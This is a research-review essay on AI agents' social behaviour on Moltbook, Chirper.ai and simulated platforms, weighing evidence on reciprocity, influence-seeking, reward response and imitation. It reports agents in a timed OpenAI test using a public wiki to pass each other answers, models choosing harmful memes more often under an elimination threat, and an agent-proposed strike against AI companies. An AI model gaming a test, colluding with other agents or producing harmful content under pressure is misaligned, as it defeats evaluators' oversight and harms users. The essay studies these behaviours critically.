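Thread depth counts the steps from a post to a comment, so a direct reply to the post has depth 1 and a reply to that reply has depth 2. Holtz found an average depth of 1.07 and a maximum of 5, while Reddit threads commonly reach 10 or more when a conversation develops. *Form Without Function* reports that 85.6% of threads with comments never went past depth 1.

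The last figure makes Moltbook look flatter than it was. The data miss some nested comments, and half of the threads had at most two commenters, so many had little chance to become deep. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia looked only at discussions with 25 to 99 comments, for which their records were more complete. Of these, 13.2% were completely flat, and the deepest comment was typically at depth 3. But discussions with ten times as many comments were only about 1.3 times as deep.

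#### Votes that lag behind comments

On Reddit, a post with ten times as many comments tends to have about ten times as many upvotes. On Moltbook, where upvotes grow in proportion to the number of comments raised to the power 0.79, it has about six times as many.

De Marzo, Marin and Garcia tested four possible reasons and rejected them all:

- Large discussions might attract more downvotes. But downvotes were only 0.31% of all votes, and their share didn't grow with the discussion.
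- Agents might vote for well-known authors whatever the size of the discussion. But the pattern also held among authors with similar karma or similar numbers of followers.
- Votes might stop arriving before comments do. But of the totals a post had after three days, 99.4% of the upvotes and 98.3% of the comments had arrived within one day.
- Large discussions might be quarrels, which earn replies but not approval. But agreement grew with size at least as much as disagreement did.

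A general reluctance to vote wouldn't explain the pattern either, since it would reduce upvotes by the same proportion in discussions of every size. These tests don't rule out repeat commenting as a cause. An agent can comment many times under a post but can presumably upvote it only once. *Form Without Function* counted 58,747 threads in which a single visiting agent wrote at least five comments. If agents repeat themselves this way in large discussions more than Reddit users do, comments would grow faster than upvotes even if the agents liked what they read.

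#### Very little open conflict

Agents on Moltbook rarely expressed disapproval. *Form Without Function* estimates that downvotes typically make up 10–20% of votes on Reddit, a far higher share than on Moltbook. It also used a language model trained on human debates to classify how comments related to earlier messages, and found conflict in only 0.01% of cases.

That second number is hard to believe. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found that about 36% of the discussions they examined had at least one comment containing a word from a list of disagreement terms. A word list is crude, but the gap is so large that the classifier probably missed polite disagreement. *Form Without Function* also labels 3.1% of posts and comments as toxic, but gives no equivalent figure for human sites. Post-training is a likely reason for any difference between the agents and humans.

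### "Without genuine goals or social motives"

*Form Without Function* examines 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments collected from Moltbook over 40 days. It draws the bold conclusion that the site's agents are "operating without genuine goals or social motives". Its best evidence is that post authors took part in only 8.6% of their own threads that had comments, compared with 30–40% on Reddit.

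The same paper offers a simpler reason for this. Until about 1 March, the checklist that agents fetched at each heartbeat had no step for finding replies to their own posts or for upvoting, although the skill file recommended upvoting. Reddit notifies users when someone replies to them, a reminder that Moltbook's agents didn't have.

Around 1 March, Moltbook rewrote the checklist, making replies the top priority and asking for upvotes. The share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4% to 4.8%, while authors' participation in their own threads stayed at about 13%. The data end four days after the first archived copy of the new checklist, so they provide little evidence of its longer-term effect.

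An agent that badly wanted followers could have checked its replies without a reminder, so the low participation is some evidence against the idea that most agents were pursuing influence on the site. But it isn't evidence that they had no goals. A celebrity who posts to a million followers and answers none of them has almost no reciprocity but may be extremely ambitious. Someone selling a token needs buyers more than conversation partners. The averages also cover more than 120,000 authors, so a few dozen agents could have pursued influence skilfully without changing them much.

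The paper's review of earlier research simply asserts that Moltbook agents have no genuine goals and no memory across sessions. The claim about memory is wrong for OpenClaw agents that keep memory files. Most agents may indeed lack genuine goals, but the data on replies and votes can't establish that.

Its evidence that comments ignored the posts above them is also weaker than it looks. The paper measures vocabulary overlap, which is the number of different words a comment and a post share divided by the number of different words in the two combined. It gives the average as 3.2% in one passage and 0.69% in another. But even if all 20 different words in a comment appear in a post with 150 different words, the overlap is only 13%. A thoughtful reply worded differently from the post would score close to zero.

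The data are much better evidence of how strongly the platform shaped the network. When Moltbook limited what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, their average first-day actions fell from 33 to 4. The new checklist included an instruction not to post merely because time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48%. Comparing Moltbook with Reddit therefore also means comparing two sets of rules, and some of the differences would probably disappear if Moltbook's software worked more like Reddit's.

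### Why the likenesses prove little

Very simple processes produce heavy tails, so the heavy tails alone do not show that agents have absorbed human social habits or that some have competed successfully for prominence.

In June 2026, AI agents taking a timed test for OpenAI discovered that they could edit a small public wiki and used it to pass each other answers. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, studied how 1,201 accounts chose where to write. In their model, each new arrival starts a new page 26% of the time. Otherwise, it picks one of the last 100 edits at random and writes on the page where that edit was made.

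Nothing in this model represents quality, prestige or a goal, but it comes close to the real concentration of agents on popular pages:

| Agents on a page | Share of pages in the model | Share of real pages |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5 | 19% | 21% |
| At least 10 | 8.4% | 9.7% |
| At least 20 | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| At least 40 | 0.5% | 0.7% |

Every edit puts a page back on the list of recent edits, where the next agent may pick it, so early luck grows into a large lead. Agents also seem to have responded to a page's visibility rather than its popularity. Among pages that had attracted similar numbers of agents, one with ten recent edits was about eight times as likely to be chosen as one with a single recent edit.

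These agents were copying whatever they had just seen, which is different from imitating human social media. On Moltbook, the same kind of copying could make a few posts very popular even if no agent had ever read Reddit.

In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) found something similar in a simulated network. They gave 500 GPT-4o mini agents the characteristics of respondents to an American election survey. The agents could post about the news, repost and follow each other. Half of each agent's feed came from accounts it followed and half from popular posts by strangers.

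The top 10% of users ended up with 75–80% of all followers, for a Gini coefficient of 0.83. Larooij and Törnberg then replaced the popular posts with the newest ones. The coefficient fell to 0.51, and the most-followed account had 56 followers on average instead of 203. Ranking by popularity therefore caused much of the inequality, but not all of it. If every user had been equally likely to gain each follower, chance alone would have produced a coefficient of about 0.21.

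Agents chose whom to follow based on biographies and recent posts, and a small elite emerged even though nothing in the design rewarded agents for becoming popular. An elite on Moltbook is therefore weak evidence that its members sought their position.

Holtz makes a similar point about how closely agents are connected. The average chain of replies between two agents on Moltbook was 2.91 steps long, slightly shorter than the average chain of friends on Facebook in the early 2010s. But many networks have short chains, including some that aren't social.

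### Why the differences don't refute imitation

Suppose someone took a million real Reddit comments and pasted each under a Moltbook post on the same subject, using a randomly chosen account. Every comment would be human-written, but the accounts would hardly ever answer each other, and no thread would develop into a conversation. Agents that copy individual posts and comments well could produce the same result, because reciprocity depends on which accounts return to which threads.

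To return to a conversation, an agent has to find the reply and remember why it matters, or at least have the earlier exchange in its context. Moltbook's early checklist didn't help agents find replies, and memory files often don't help them enough with remembering why those replies matter. So one-way networks are mainly evidence against a stronger version of the imitation explanation, in which each agent plays the same human character on every visit. We would expect an agent that kept playing an influencer, for example, to go back and thank a few fans.

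The same observation is also hard to explain as influence-seeking, since answering fans is an easy way to keep them. But an agent seeking influence might find that a new post earns more attention than a reply, in which case ignoring its fans would serve its goal. To distinguish these cases, we would need to know how much attention replies earned and whether the agent could find out.

### How well do collective effects survive better controls?

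Simulations let researchers control what agents see, but a simulation's design can also predetermine its result. The September 2026 update of *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) audits 576 simulation studies from 350 papers. It checks whether the agents had varied profiles, really interacted and kept memories. It also checks whether the instructions left the result open, whether the agents were unaware of what the experiment was testing, and whether researchers compared the outcome with data on real people.

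The study failed at least one of these requirements in 91.1% of cases. Six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, identified the purpose of an experiment from its instructions 65.2% of the time on average. This matters because a model that has read about a famous experiment can imitate the published result.

The auditors then repeated five experiments with better controls:

| Experiment | What the auditors changed | Result |
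|---|---|---|
| Belief in fake news | Removed an order to show confirmation bias | Believers fell from 56.1% to 32.8% of agents |
| Balanced friendships, such as "the enemy of my enemy is my friend" | Hid the list of friends and enemies, so agents had to work it out from conversation | Balanced groups of three fell from 60.7% to 34.4% |
| Passing a message along a chain | Removed an order to be as accurate as possible | The meaning drifted faster |
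| Following the crowd | Replaced a tally of other agents' answers with a discussion | Agents changed their answers less often |
| Growth of a social network | Hid how many friends each agent had | The heavy tail remained |

In the original friendship experiment, agents often named the relevant theory from social psychology in their reasoning. Once they had to infer who was friends with whom, they tended to keep both friends even if the two were enemies.

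*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, October 2026) cites the audit as finding that most reported collective effects vanish or reverse under proper controls. This overstates the audit's findings. The auditors re-ran only five experiments, which they chose partly because each broke one of their rules, and some of the effects shrank without vanishing. The 91.1% figure is the share of studies with design flaws, not the share with false results. The heavy tail's survival is also telling, since many different processes produce heavy tails.

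Chen's own experiments show how much a control can matter. Agents in two groups with arbitrary names divided ten points between a member of their own group and a member of the other. With no history between the groups, GPT-4.1 mini's favouritism towards its own group was 6.2 points higher when it could see the group names. When it could also keep points for itself, the names added only 1.8 points. The effect shrank in all twelve OpenAI models where it had been large. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 divided the points almost evenly in both versions.

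Agents responded more to what they had seen others do. When Chen showed them a record of their own group favouring the other side, all fifteen OpenAI models did the same. This looks more like copying the group than being loyal to it.

The contrast between choices that require a sacrifice and those that don't also applies to Moltbook. An agent that pledges loyalty to a king or joins a republic usually gives up nothing, and a model may readily play a role under those conditions but drop it when it has something to lose.

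## Do agents change their behaviour when it earns them attention?

How an agent reacts to success is better evidence of what it wants than a pledge it can make without giving anything up. An agent that seeks influence should write more posts like the ones that earned it votes, while an agent that only continues the text it is given has no reason to single out its own successful posts.

Two studies of Moltbook's first weeks reached opposite conclusions about whether agents respond to attention. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *MoltNet* that agents "respond strongly to social rewards", but Li, Li and Zhou (2026) conclude in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* that agents ignore them. (Neither Li is the one who studied posting times.) The data don't show which models ran the agents, but Claude Opus 4.5 was probably the most common.

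### Do agents post more after a popular post?

Feng and colleagues merged ten public datasets into one covering 148,335 agents and 1,044,201 posts from 27 January to 28 February 2026. For each agent with at least one upvoted post, they calculated what share of its posts came after its highest-scoring one. They treat a share above 50% as a sign that success made the agent more active.

Feng and colleagues then ranked about 45,000 agents by karma. The average share fell from about 60% among the agents with the most karma to about 35% near the middle of the ranking, where agents had only 5 karma. Further down, agents had posted so little that the average fluctuated. They conclude that votes make agents post more, especially the popular ones.

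But we shouldn't expect a score of 50% from an agent that ignores its votes. If an agent has made n posts, and each is equally likely to be its best, the expected share is:

(n − 1) ÷ 2n

The best post counts towards the total but can't come after itself, which matters a lot when an agent has few posts.

| Posts by the agent | Expected share after the best post |
|---|---|
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 33% |
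| 5 | 40% |
| 10 | 45% |
| 100 | 49.5% |

Karma adds up over everything an agent writes, so agents with more karma have usually posted more. We would therefore expect a decline from almost 50% to about 35% even if votes had no effect on anyone.

The remaining figure, the 60% at the top of the ranking, is higher than chance predicts. It could be a real reaction to success, but the measure counts posts and doesn't account for how quickly the agent made them. An agent that posts once a day for 30 days and has its best post on day 12 scores 60% without changing its pace.

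Many agents probably had their most popular post early, because attention became scarcer. In the data that Li and colleagues collected up to 8 February, 81% of posts had at least one comment, compared with only 34% over the whole period that Feng and colleagues cover. The two datasets differ in other ways, but such a large drop suggests that later posts were much less likely to become an agent's most popular.

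Ties could also raise the share. Most posts on Moltbook get few votes or none, so many agents must have several posts tied for best, and the formula doesn't specify which one counts. If the earliest counts, an agent with ten posts that have one upvote each scores 90%.

### Does success change what agents post about?

Feng and colleagues also tested whether popular agents stop acting in character. They used the description on each agent's public profile as its persona, since the persona file is hidden. A small language model turned each text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then compared pairs of texts by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and around 0 when the texts have nothing in common.

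Researchers examined 9,214 agents with a profile of at least 50 characters and at least three posts. The average similarity between an agent's posts and its profile fell from 0.345 before its most upvoted post to 0.256 after it. Similarity fell for 71% of the agents, and a decline was especially likely among agents with very popular posts.

The agents' posts had little to do with their profiles in the first place, so this doesn't show that agents abandon their identities for votes. Feng and colleagues paired posts and comments with the profiles of random agents and set the threshold for a match so that only 5% of these random pairs passed. Of the posts paired with their real author's profile, 5.8% passed, barely more than chance. For comments, the figure was 11%.

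Agents could have been in character despite the low rate. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* quotes Eudaemon_0's profile, which describes the agent as "a guiding spirit oriented toward flourishing". A post about a software bug wouldn't resemble that description, even if Eudaemon_0 wrote it exactly as a guiding spirit would.

There are also good reasons for similarity to fall without any votes. New agents often begin by introducing themselves, and an introduction naturally resembles a profile. Among agents active for at least a week, Feng and colleagues found that average similarity fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 by the seventh, in an analysis that took no account of votes. (These figures can't be on the same scale as the 0.345 and 0.256, because even random pairs had a median of 0.491.)

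#### The token flood

The largest problem is the number of posts that agents published to create units of a Moltbook token. Under a system called mbc-20, they could do this by including a short line of code in a post. On 9 February alone they published 356,389 such posts, 96% of all posts on the site that day. Token posts make up 57% of all posts in the dataset. Some agents objected, and one complained that its feed was "90% JSON blobs" (JSON is the format of the code).

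An agent could appear to respond to votes in both of the ways that Feng and colleagues report, even if it never looked at its votes. Suppose it writes four posts in early February, of which the second is the most popular, and then publishes six token posts on the 9th. The token posts raise the share of its posts that came after its most popular one from half to eight out of ten. They also lower its similarity to its profile, because a line of code resembles hardly anyone's profile.

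The token posts could be a response to a reward, but the reward was a token that someone might sell. An operator who wanted the token could have ordered the agent to create it.

Feng and colleagues don't describe removing token posts from either test. They also don't compare their results with what happens after an ordinary post. Short of randomly assigning votes, the easiest improvement would be to pick a random post by each agent and run the same calculations as if it were the most popular. If 71% of agents also drift away from their profiles after a random post, votes aren't the cause.

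### Do agents write more like their popular posts?

Li and colleagues included a comparison of this kind. Their data run from the site's launch to 8 February, the day before the flood, and contain 290,251 posts by 38,830 agents. They also removed any post that appeared word for word more than 1,000 times.

They divide an agent's posts, in order, into groups of, for example, ten. Within each group, they pick out the top 30% and the bottom 30% by score, here the best three posts and the worst three. Then they check whether the next ten posts are closer in meaning to the best three and further from the worst three. Distance is 1 minus cosine similarity, measured between the average of one set of posts and the average of another. They call the result net progress:

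net progress = (change in distance from the worst posts) − (change in distance from the best posts)

For example, say that an agent's three best posts are tips on gaining followers and its three worst are bug reports. Its current ten posts are, on average, at a distance of 0.30 from both. The table shows what net progress would be for three different sets of next posts. (The numbers are invented.)

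| Next ten posts | Distance from the best | Distance from the worst | Net progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly tips on gaining followers | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.15 − (−0.10) = 0.25 |
| Mostly poems | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 − 0.20 = 0 |
| Mostly bug reports | 0.45 | 0.20 | −0.10 − 0.15 = −0.25 |

An agent gets credit only for moving in the direction its votes favoured, so one that changes the subject for other reasons, like the agent that starts writing poems, gets none.

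An agent that ignores its votes will still sometimes move in that direction by chance. To find out how often, Li and colleagues shuffled the scores among the posts in each group and recalculated net progress. Shuffling leaves the writing unchanged but removes any connection between the posts and their scores. If agents learn from votes, net progress should be higher with the real scores than with the shuffled ones.

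With the real scores, net progress clustered tightly around zero, and its distribution overlapped almost perfectly with the distribution for shuffled scores. Comparing wording instead of meaning gave the same result.

#### Do agents copy the posts they comment on?

Li and colleagues also tested whether agents pick up ideas from each other. They compared each post an agent commented on with about 20 posts the agent had written before commenting and 20 it wrote afterwards. As a baseline, they did the same for random posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on. Agents' later posts were no closer than their earlier ones to the posts they had commented on, and the results largely overlapped with the baseline.

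This seems to count against the feedback loop in which boastful feeds make agents boast, though it tests only for a lasting effect. Twenty posts take ten hours at Moltbook's limit of one every 30 minutes, and more than three days at one per four-hour heartbeat. By then the original post has usually left the agent's context. An agent could copy a boast right after reading it and return to normal on its next visit, and its average over 20 posts would barely change.

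### Can both studies be right?

The two studies contradict each other less than their conclusions do, because they measured different things.

| | Feng and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 27 January to 28 February | Launch to 8 February |
| Token flood | Included | Not in the data |
| What they measured after popular posts | Number of posts, similarity to the agent's profile | Similarity to the agent's own best and worst posts |
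| Comparison | None | The same posts with shuffled scores |
| Finding | More posts, less like the profile | No movement towards what earned votes |

Both sets of numbers could be accurate. An agent could post more often after a success without changing what it writes, or move away from its profile without moving towards its popular posts, like the agent that started writing poems. But the study with a proper comparison found no reaction, and the reaction in the other study has several explanations that don't involve votes.

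If agents do post more after a success, any of the three explanations could account for it. An agent seeking influence would build on its success, and so would a model imitating an influencer. An operator who sees a post get attention may also tell the agent to write more.

It is more informative that the agents did not move towards popular posts. This is evidence against the idea that most of the busy agents were pursuing votes skilfully, and equally against the idea that they consistently played influencers, since influencers study their successes. It fits better with agents that start each session from the same persona file and write whatever suits the page. Li and colleagues also suspect that an agent's direction comes from its model or initial prompt.

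The test excluded agents with fewer than 20 posts because it needed two groups of ten from each, and the average agent had written only seven or eight. If a few dozen agents chased votes, they would not be visible in a distribution of thousands. The test also can't detect an agent that keeps its subject and wording but learns to post at a better time or in a busier forum.

### Could agents have learned from their votes?

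An agent can't respond to votes it doesn't know about. To learn from them, it has to look up how its earlier posts did, connect the scores with what it wrote, and keep the conclusion somewhere it will read before posting again. OpenClaw's memory files allow this, but *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* reports that they are optional. Until about March, Moltbook's checklist didn't even remind agents to look for replies.

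Many agents also had very little feedback to learn from, and an agent whose posts nearly all score zero can't tell which of them were better. *Form Without Function* analyses data up to 9 March, in which 53.9% of posts received no upvotes and 99.1% received no downvotes. Of the 6.7 million comments, 97.3% received no upvotes.

The same problem weakens the net progress test. If eight of an agent's ten posts have no votes, its "best" three include at least one of those eight, and its "worst" three are an arbitrary selection from them. Posts got more attention in the period Li and colleagues studied, so ties were probably less common in their data, but some of the scores they compared must have been mostly noise.

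So a null result could mean that agents didn't care about votes, or that they cared but couldn't learn from them. To tell which, we could study agents that checked their scores. One candidate is osmarks, the agent that listed its occupation as speedrunning karma. The profile quoted in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* also calls it an "LLM simulacrum" of gollark/osmarks, apparently a person's online names. If the profile is accurate, the agent that most openly declared karma as its aim was playing a human character. Nobody has published an analysis of whether its posts changed with its scores.

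### Agents with memory on Chirper.ai

Chirper.ai, the older network for AI agents, gives every agent a memory of its past posts and actions. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) covers about 32,000 of its agents and 7 million posts in English from April 2023 to May 2024. These agents ran on much older models than Moltbook's. Each repeatedly chose an action from a list that included posting, replying, liking, searching and following another agent.

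In contrast to the Moltbook result, Hashemi and Macy find strong signs of social influence. Agents' posts gradually became less like their backstories, the initial prompts that define their characters. Agents connected by a follow also became more alike the longer the connection lasted, and their similarity grew about sixfold in a year. This convergence also occurred among 4,805 agents that had no backstory, so it can't be simply the result of similar characters gradually revealing their similarity.

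Information about an agent's connections also helped to predict its opinions. Hashemi and Macy trained a model to predict whether an agent leaned liberal or conservative. The model's accuracy score was 64 out of 100 with only the agent's backstory as input, and 69 when the posts and opinions of connected agents were added.

Two agents can become alike without influencing each other, though. If all agents on the site became more similar over the year, for example because the platform changed its model, connected agents would too. One sign of this in the study is that a program for detecting AI writing identified the agents' posts more easily as time went on. Agents may also have stopped following those they no longer resembled, so that only similar pairs stayed connected for a year. Hashemi and Macy acknowledge that their evidence is descriptive and can't establish causes.

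If the influence is real, it plausibly appeared on Chirper.ai and not on Moltbook because Chirper.ai agents had a record of what they had done and the study covers a year instead of twelve days. But becoming more like the agents you follow is different from seeking influence over them, and is what we would expect of a model that copies what it reads.

The study comes closer to this question when it compares the attention that toxic and ordinary posts received. About 31% of agents had published at least one post that an automated tool rated toxic. Of these agents, 80% got slightly more attention for their ordinary posts, while the other 20% got far more for their toxic ones. If agents seek attention, those in the first group should become less toxic and those in the second more toxic. Hashemi and Macy didn't test this, but their data might allow it.

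### When a platform changes its rewards

Another test is to change what earns a reward and see whether agents change their behaviour. *Incentive Pathologies in a Live LLM Agent Arena* (Lei and Lei, 2026) reports such a change on AITRAP, a platform where agents earn credits by adding steps to shared chains of reasoning. The study covers nine days in October 2026, and the platform had only 22 agents, each running on a different model, mostly from the major Chinese developers.

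On 19 October, the top four agents had 97.2% of the total activity score. The platform then adjusted its tax on daily earnings and, two days later, increased the rewards for certain actions, such as merging lines of reasoning. By 25 October, the top four's share had fallen to 49.4%, or 56.7% if agents that may belong together count as one. The top ten still had more than 92%.

This apparently strong response to incentives may have another cause, because the platform had also changed the code that selects the agents' actions. The old code favoured extending existing chains, and removing that preference would change what agents did even if they all ignored their credits. Lei and Lei therefore don't attribute the drop to any single change. They also report the mix of actions only from after the update, so we can't check whether agents moved to actions that earned more credits.

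The platform promised ten times the usual credits for extending a long chain, but Lei and Lei calculate that the real multiplier was typically 2.85. An agent that extended its own work got no bonus and prevented others from earning one at that point. An agent could have tried to maximise its credits and failed because it believed the announcement.

Lei Zhenbing, the first author, created the platform, made both changes and posted three test items through one agent's account, all of which is disclosed in the study. Because there were so few agents and several changes came in quick succession, the study mainly shows how hard it is to learn about motives from a live platform.

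### Karma in a controlled market

In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) controlled the rewards in a simulation where an agent plays an investor in memes. Each round, the agent reads a news article and a Reddit-style discussion about a real viral event, such as Will Smith slapping Chris Rock. It then picks one of several memes and a community to post it in, and earns karma according to how popular the meme is and how well it suits the community.

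Sakib and colleagues label as harmful the memes that contain slurs, mock people for a disability or their ethnicity, present invented claims as fact, or call for harm. But when they sorted 380 of the agents' "harmful" choices by hand, they judged 228 merely edgy, so it is safer to treat the category as the most extreme posts. According to the prompt, edgy or offensive memes have a 30% chance of removal, with a karma penalty.

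The extreme memes were a bad investment. In the right community, a good joke earns 6b karma, where b depends on the meme's popularity. An extreme meme earns 6b if it stays up and loses 4b if moderators remove it, so on average it earns:

0.7 × 6b − 0.3 × 4b = 3b

Extreme memes had slightly higher values of b, but not nearly enough to make up the difference. In all 98 events used in the experiments, the best extreme meme had a lower expected return than the best joke, with an average of 2,854 karma compared with 5,425. The prompt did not include these payoffs, so an agent had to guess them or learn them from its results.

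Sakib and colleagues tested ten models from four families, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Mistral Large and Qwen3-235B. The models chose extreme memes between 26% and 79% of the time under ordinary conditions. All ten chose extreme memes more often, by 14.8 percentage points on average, when they faced a much higher karma target, a record of recent losses and a threat of elimination.

#### Asking for more karma

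The researchers varied each part of the pressure separately to find out which mattered. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-32B each went through the same 33 events in every condition. In one condition, the researchers gave the agent no target and no threat, but told it to pursue karma aggressively because karma was "the only measure of success in this simulation".

| Change to the prompt | Change in extreme choices (percentage points) | 95% interval |
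|---|---|---|
| Ask for as much karma as possible | −2.0 | −12.2 to +8.2 |
| Add threatening language only | −3.0 | −10.1 to +3.0 |
| Double the karma target | −1.0 | −10.2 to +8.2 |
| Add a rule that eliminates agents with too little karma | +9.2 | +1.0 to +17.3 |
| Add aggressive wording to that rule | +2.0 | −7.1 to +11.1 |

Asking for more karma did not make the agents more extreme on average, although the interval is wide enough to include a moderate effect in either direction. Results also differed between models, with extreme choices falling from 27.3% to 15.2% for GPT-5.1 and rising from 51.5% to 59.4% for Qwen3-32B.

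This is not evidence that the models were indifferent to karma. Extreme memes earned less, so an agent good at earning karma should have chosen fewer of them, as GPT-5.1 did. Qwen3-32B may have followed the common belief that outrage gets attention, which was false in this market. But each model made only about 33 choices in each condition, so both changes could be due to chance.

Only the elimination rule had a clear effect, even when it was worded calmly. The size of that effect is uncertain, because it was about 20 points in an earlier, less controlled run with the same three models. That run also showed a 9.3-point increase from the higher target alone, which the later experiment did not reproduce.

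Sakib and colleagues repeated the pressured condition with the model advising a client instead of investing for itself, and extreme choices rose by another 9.1 points on average, mostly because of Gemini 3 Flash. This counts against interpreting the effect of the elimination rule as a wish to survive, because models that took risks to save themselves should have been more careful with no stake of their own. The result fits imitation rather well, since a desperate investor who bets everything on a long shot is a familiar character, and a model can also write that character's part when it is advising someone else.

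#### Raising the cost

The other experiment raised the chance of removal from 30% to 50% and disclosed this in the prompt. Extreme memes then earned an average of 504 karma per choice, compared with 3,076 for all other memes, yet agents did not choose them less often. The rate at which agents chose extreme memes went from 30.3% to 36.4% under neutral conditions and from 40.4% to 42.6% under full pressure, and neither change is statistically significant.

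Agents that were good at pursuing karma should have moved away from a choice that earned a sixth as much karma. The prompt showed them their karma balance and recent results, so they could hardly have been unaware of their scores, as many agents on Moltbook might have been. They didn't improve with experience either. None of the ten models showed a significant trend in extreme choices from the first round to the last, although the runs were too short to rule out a slow one.

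One result suggests that agents did respond to the odds. When Sakib and colleagues lowered the chance of removal to 20% for four models, extreme choices under pressure rose by 8 to 17 points, while choices under ordinary conditions hardly changed. Pressure may therefore make models more sensitive to risk, but it is unclear why they would respond to a lower risk and not a higher one.

Sakib and colleagues also ran a tournament in which the ten models competed and could see a leaderboard. They report that agents chose extreme memes in 63.3% of rounds that followed a removal and only 34.5% of rounds that didn't, and conclude that punishment doesn't deter. But most removals happen to agents that often choose extreme memes. Even two agents that never react to anything would produce a gap like this if one chose extreme memes in 90% of rounds and the other in 20%. If moderators removed 30% of those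 memes, the pair would choose extreme memes in 77% of rounds that followed a removal and 51% of the others. The tournament figures therefore don't show that removal made any agent more extreme, nor do they show strong deterrence.

Comparing the risks agents took when winning and losing is a better test of status-seeking. Agents chose extreme memes at practically the same rate above the middle of the leaderboard (37.2%) as below it (37.8%), so they didn't take more risks when they were losing.

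Before each choice, the agents had to state whether their priority was karma, ethics or avoiding risk. Under pressure, they named karma from the first round onwards. But all ten models would have earned more karma by picking the joke in every round, so when an agent says it wants karma, that is a poor guide to whether it will act effectively to get it.

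## Do agents carry out what they announce, and what if role-play has real effects?

An announced plan is easier to check than a stated wish, because it usually implies a next step that other people could see. For example, an agent that announces it has founded a republic should soon be doing something to build it. If it does nothing, the manifesto was probably just a piece of writing, like a character's speech in a novel. The manifesto may have been a plan if the agent does act on it, though not necessarily the agent's own plan.

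### What became of the first weekend's projects

Scott Alexander surveyed Moltbook on Astral Codex Ten when the site was four days old and most agents probably ran on Claude Opus 4.5. He wrote that it was "already a graveyard of abandoned projects". Most projects were supported only by the agent that started them. In a few cases, one or two other agents wrote "I will help", but this had no lasting effect.

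| What agents announced | What Alexander found |
|---|---|
| A market where agents hire humans for small jobs | No humans or agents taking part |
| A research study | One post, then nothing |
| Action against spammers | Vague complaints |
| A strike on 1 March | Two other agents offering to join |
| The religions Emergence and Crustafarianism | Still active after three days, with dozens or hundreds of adherents |
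| Payment for reviewing a product | At least one agent that apparently did the job and got paid |

The agent ClaudeAlliance proposed the strike. Because it isn't obvious how an agent could withhold its labour, ClaudeAlliance suggested that agents strike against the AI companies by switching to open-source models for 24 hours. Alexander thought the demands were too vague for anyone to meet, but he said in advance that even a small strike would move him towards treating Moltbook as real. A strike of this kind, such as three agents switching models on 1 March, would be hard to detect from the site because posts don't show which model wrote them.

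The paid reviews are the clearest case of agents doing what they said they would, and Alexander was willing to believe they did it without human help. Unlike founding a religion, the job was short, had a clear end, and came with instructions from another agent.

#### Was the work too long for them?

Alexander thinks the agents abandoned their projects because they weren't capable enough. Claude Opus 4.5 had a "time horizon" of about four hours, which he took to mean that without guidance it could only do what a human could do in four hours. A person can think up a religion and write its manifesto in that time, but can't build a lasting faith.

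The figure comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which a model should succeed half the time. (It has nothing to do with the four-hour heartbeat that woke agents on Moltbook.) METR runs a model on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve that can be written as:

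chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is how long the task takes a human, h is the model's horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 4.8 hours and b is 0.6 (a value chosen for illustration), the model succeeds at 72% of one-hour tasks and 28% of 24-hour tasks, so the horizon is not a hard limit. According to a comment under the LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, Claude Opus 4.5 solved a quarter of the tasks that take humans two to four hours, but about half of those that take four to sixteen.

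The horizon also measures difficulty, not how long an agent can keep going. METR, for example, counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By the same reasoning, posting a daily reminder about a strike for a month is a one-minute task done thirty times, well within the abilities of Claude Opus 4.5. Persuading reluctant agents to join is harder, because each refusal requires a new approach.

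A short horizon can explain why an agent's movement failed, but not why the agent never mentioned it again. The agent may have kept no note of the project, or it may never have had a goal beyond writing the post. An agent that wanted a following and had working memory files should at least have tried the easy next steps.

#### The agent that kept going

Eudaemon_0 came closest to a sustained campaign, repeatedly calling for encrypted messaging through its operator's app. Alexander saw this as excessive loyalty more than rebellion, perhaps with some direct human control.

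The agent also promoted a second cause, which had no obvious commercial purpose. In "Ikhlas vs. Riya: The Agent Sincerity Problem Nobody Talks About", it wrote about two terms from Islamic ethics, ikhlas (roughly, sincerity) and riya (showing off). It had learned them from AI-Noon, an agent that reminded its operator of prayer times, and soon mentioned them everywhere. Astral Codex Ten quotes an observer who called the distinction "the first AI meme".

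Alexander guessed that the messaging app kept AI-Noon's words permanently in Eudaemon_0's context. If so, a campaign against showing off lasted because of a software feature and required no special commitment from the agent. He suspected that the religions, too, survived because of human guidance or a standing instruction to keep working on them. Even so, mentions of the lobster religion had almost disappeared from Exame's sample of posts by the autumn.

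### Did any agent stay influential?

An agent could abandon every project and still build a lasting reputation. To look for agents with lasting reputations, Li and colleagues drew a network for each recorded day from 28 January to 8 February, with an arrow from every commenter to the agent it answered. They calculated each agent's PageRank, a score that Google originally used to rank web pages. An agent scores highly if many agents reply to it, especially if those agents get many replies themselves.

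The researchers sorted the scores from highest to lowest and looked for the largest drop between neighbours. Every agent above the drop counted as a "supernode". If the top scores were 9, 8, 3 and 2.5, for example, there would be two supernodes. The number of supernodes stayed in single digits as the site grew, and different agents held these positions on different days. Li and colleagues conclude that influence on Moltbook was transient.

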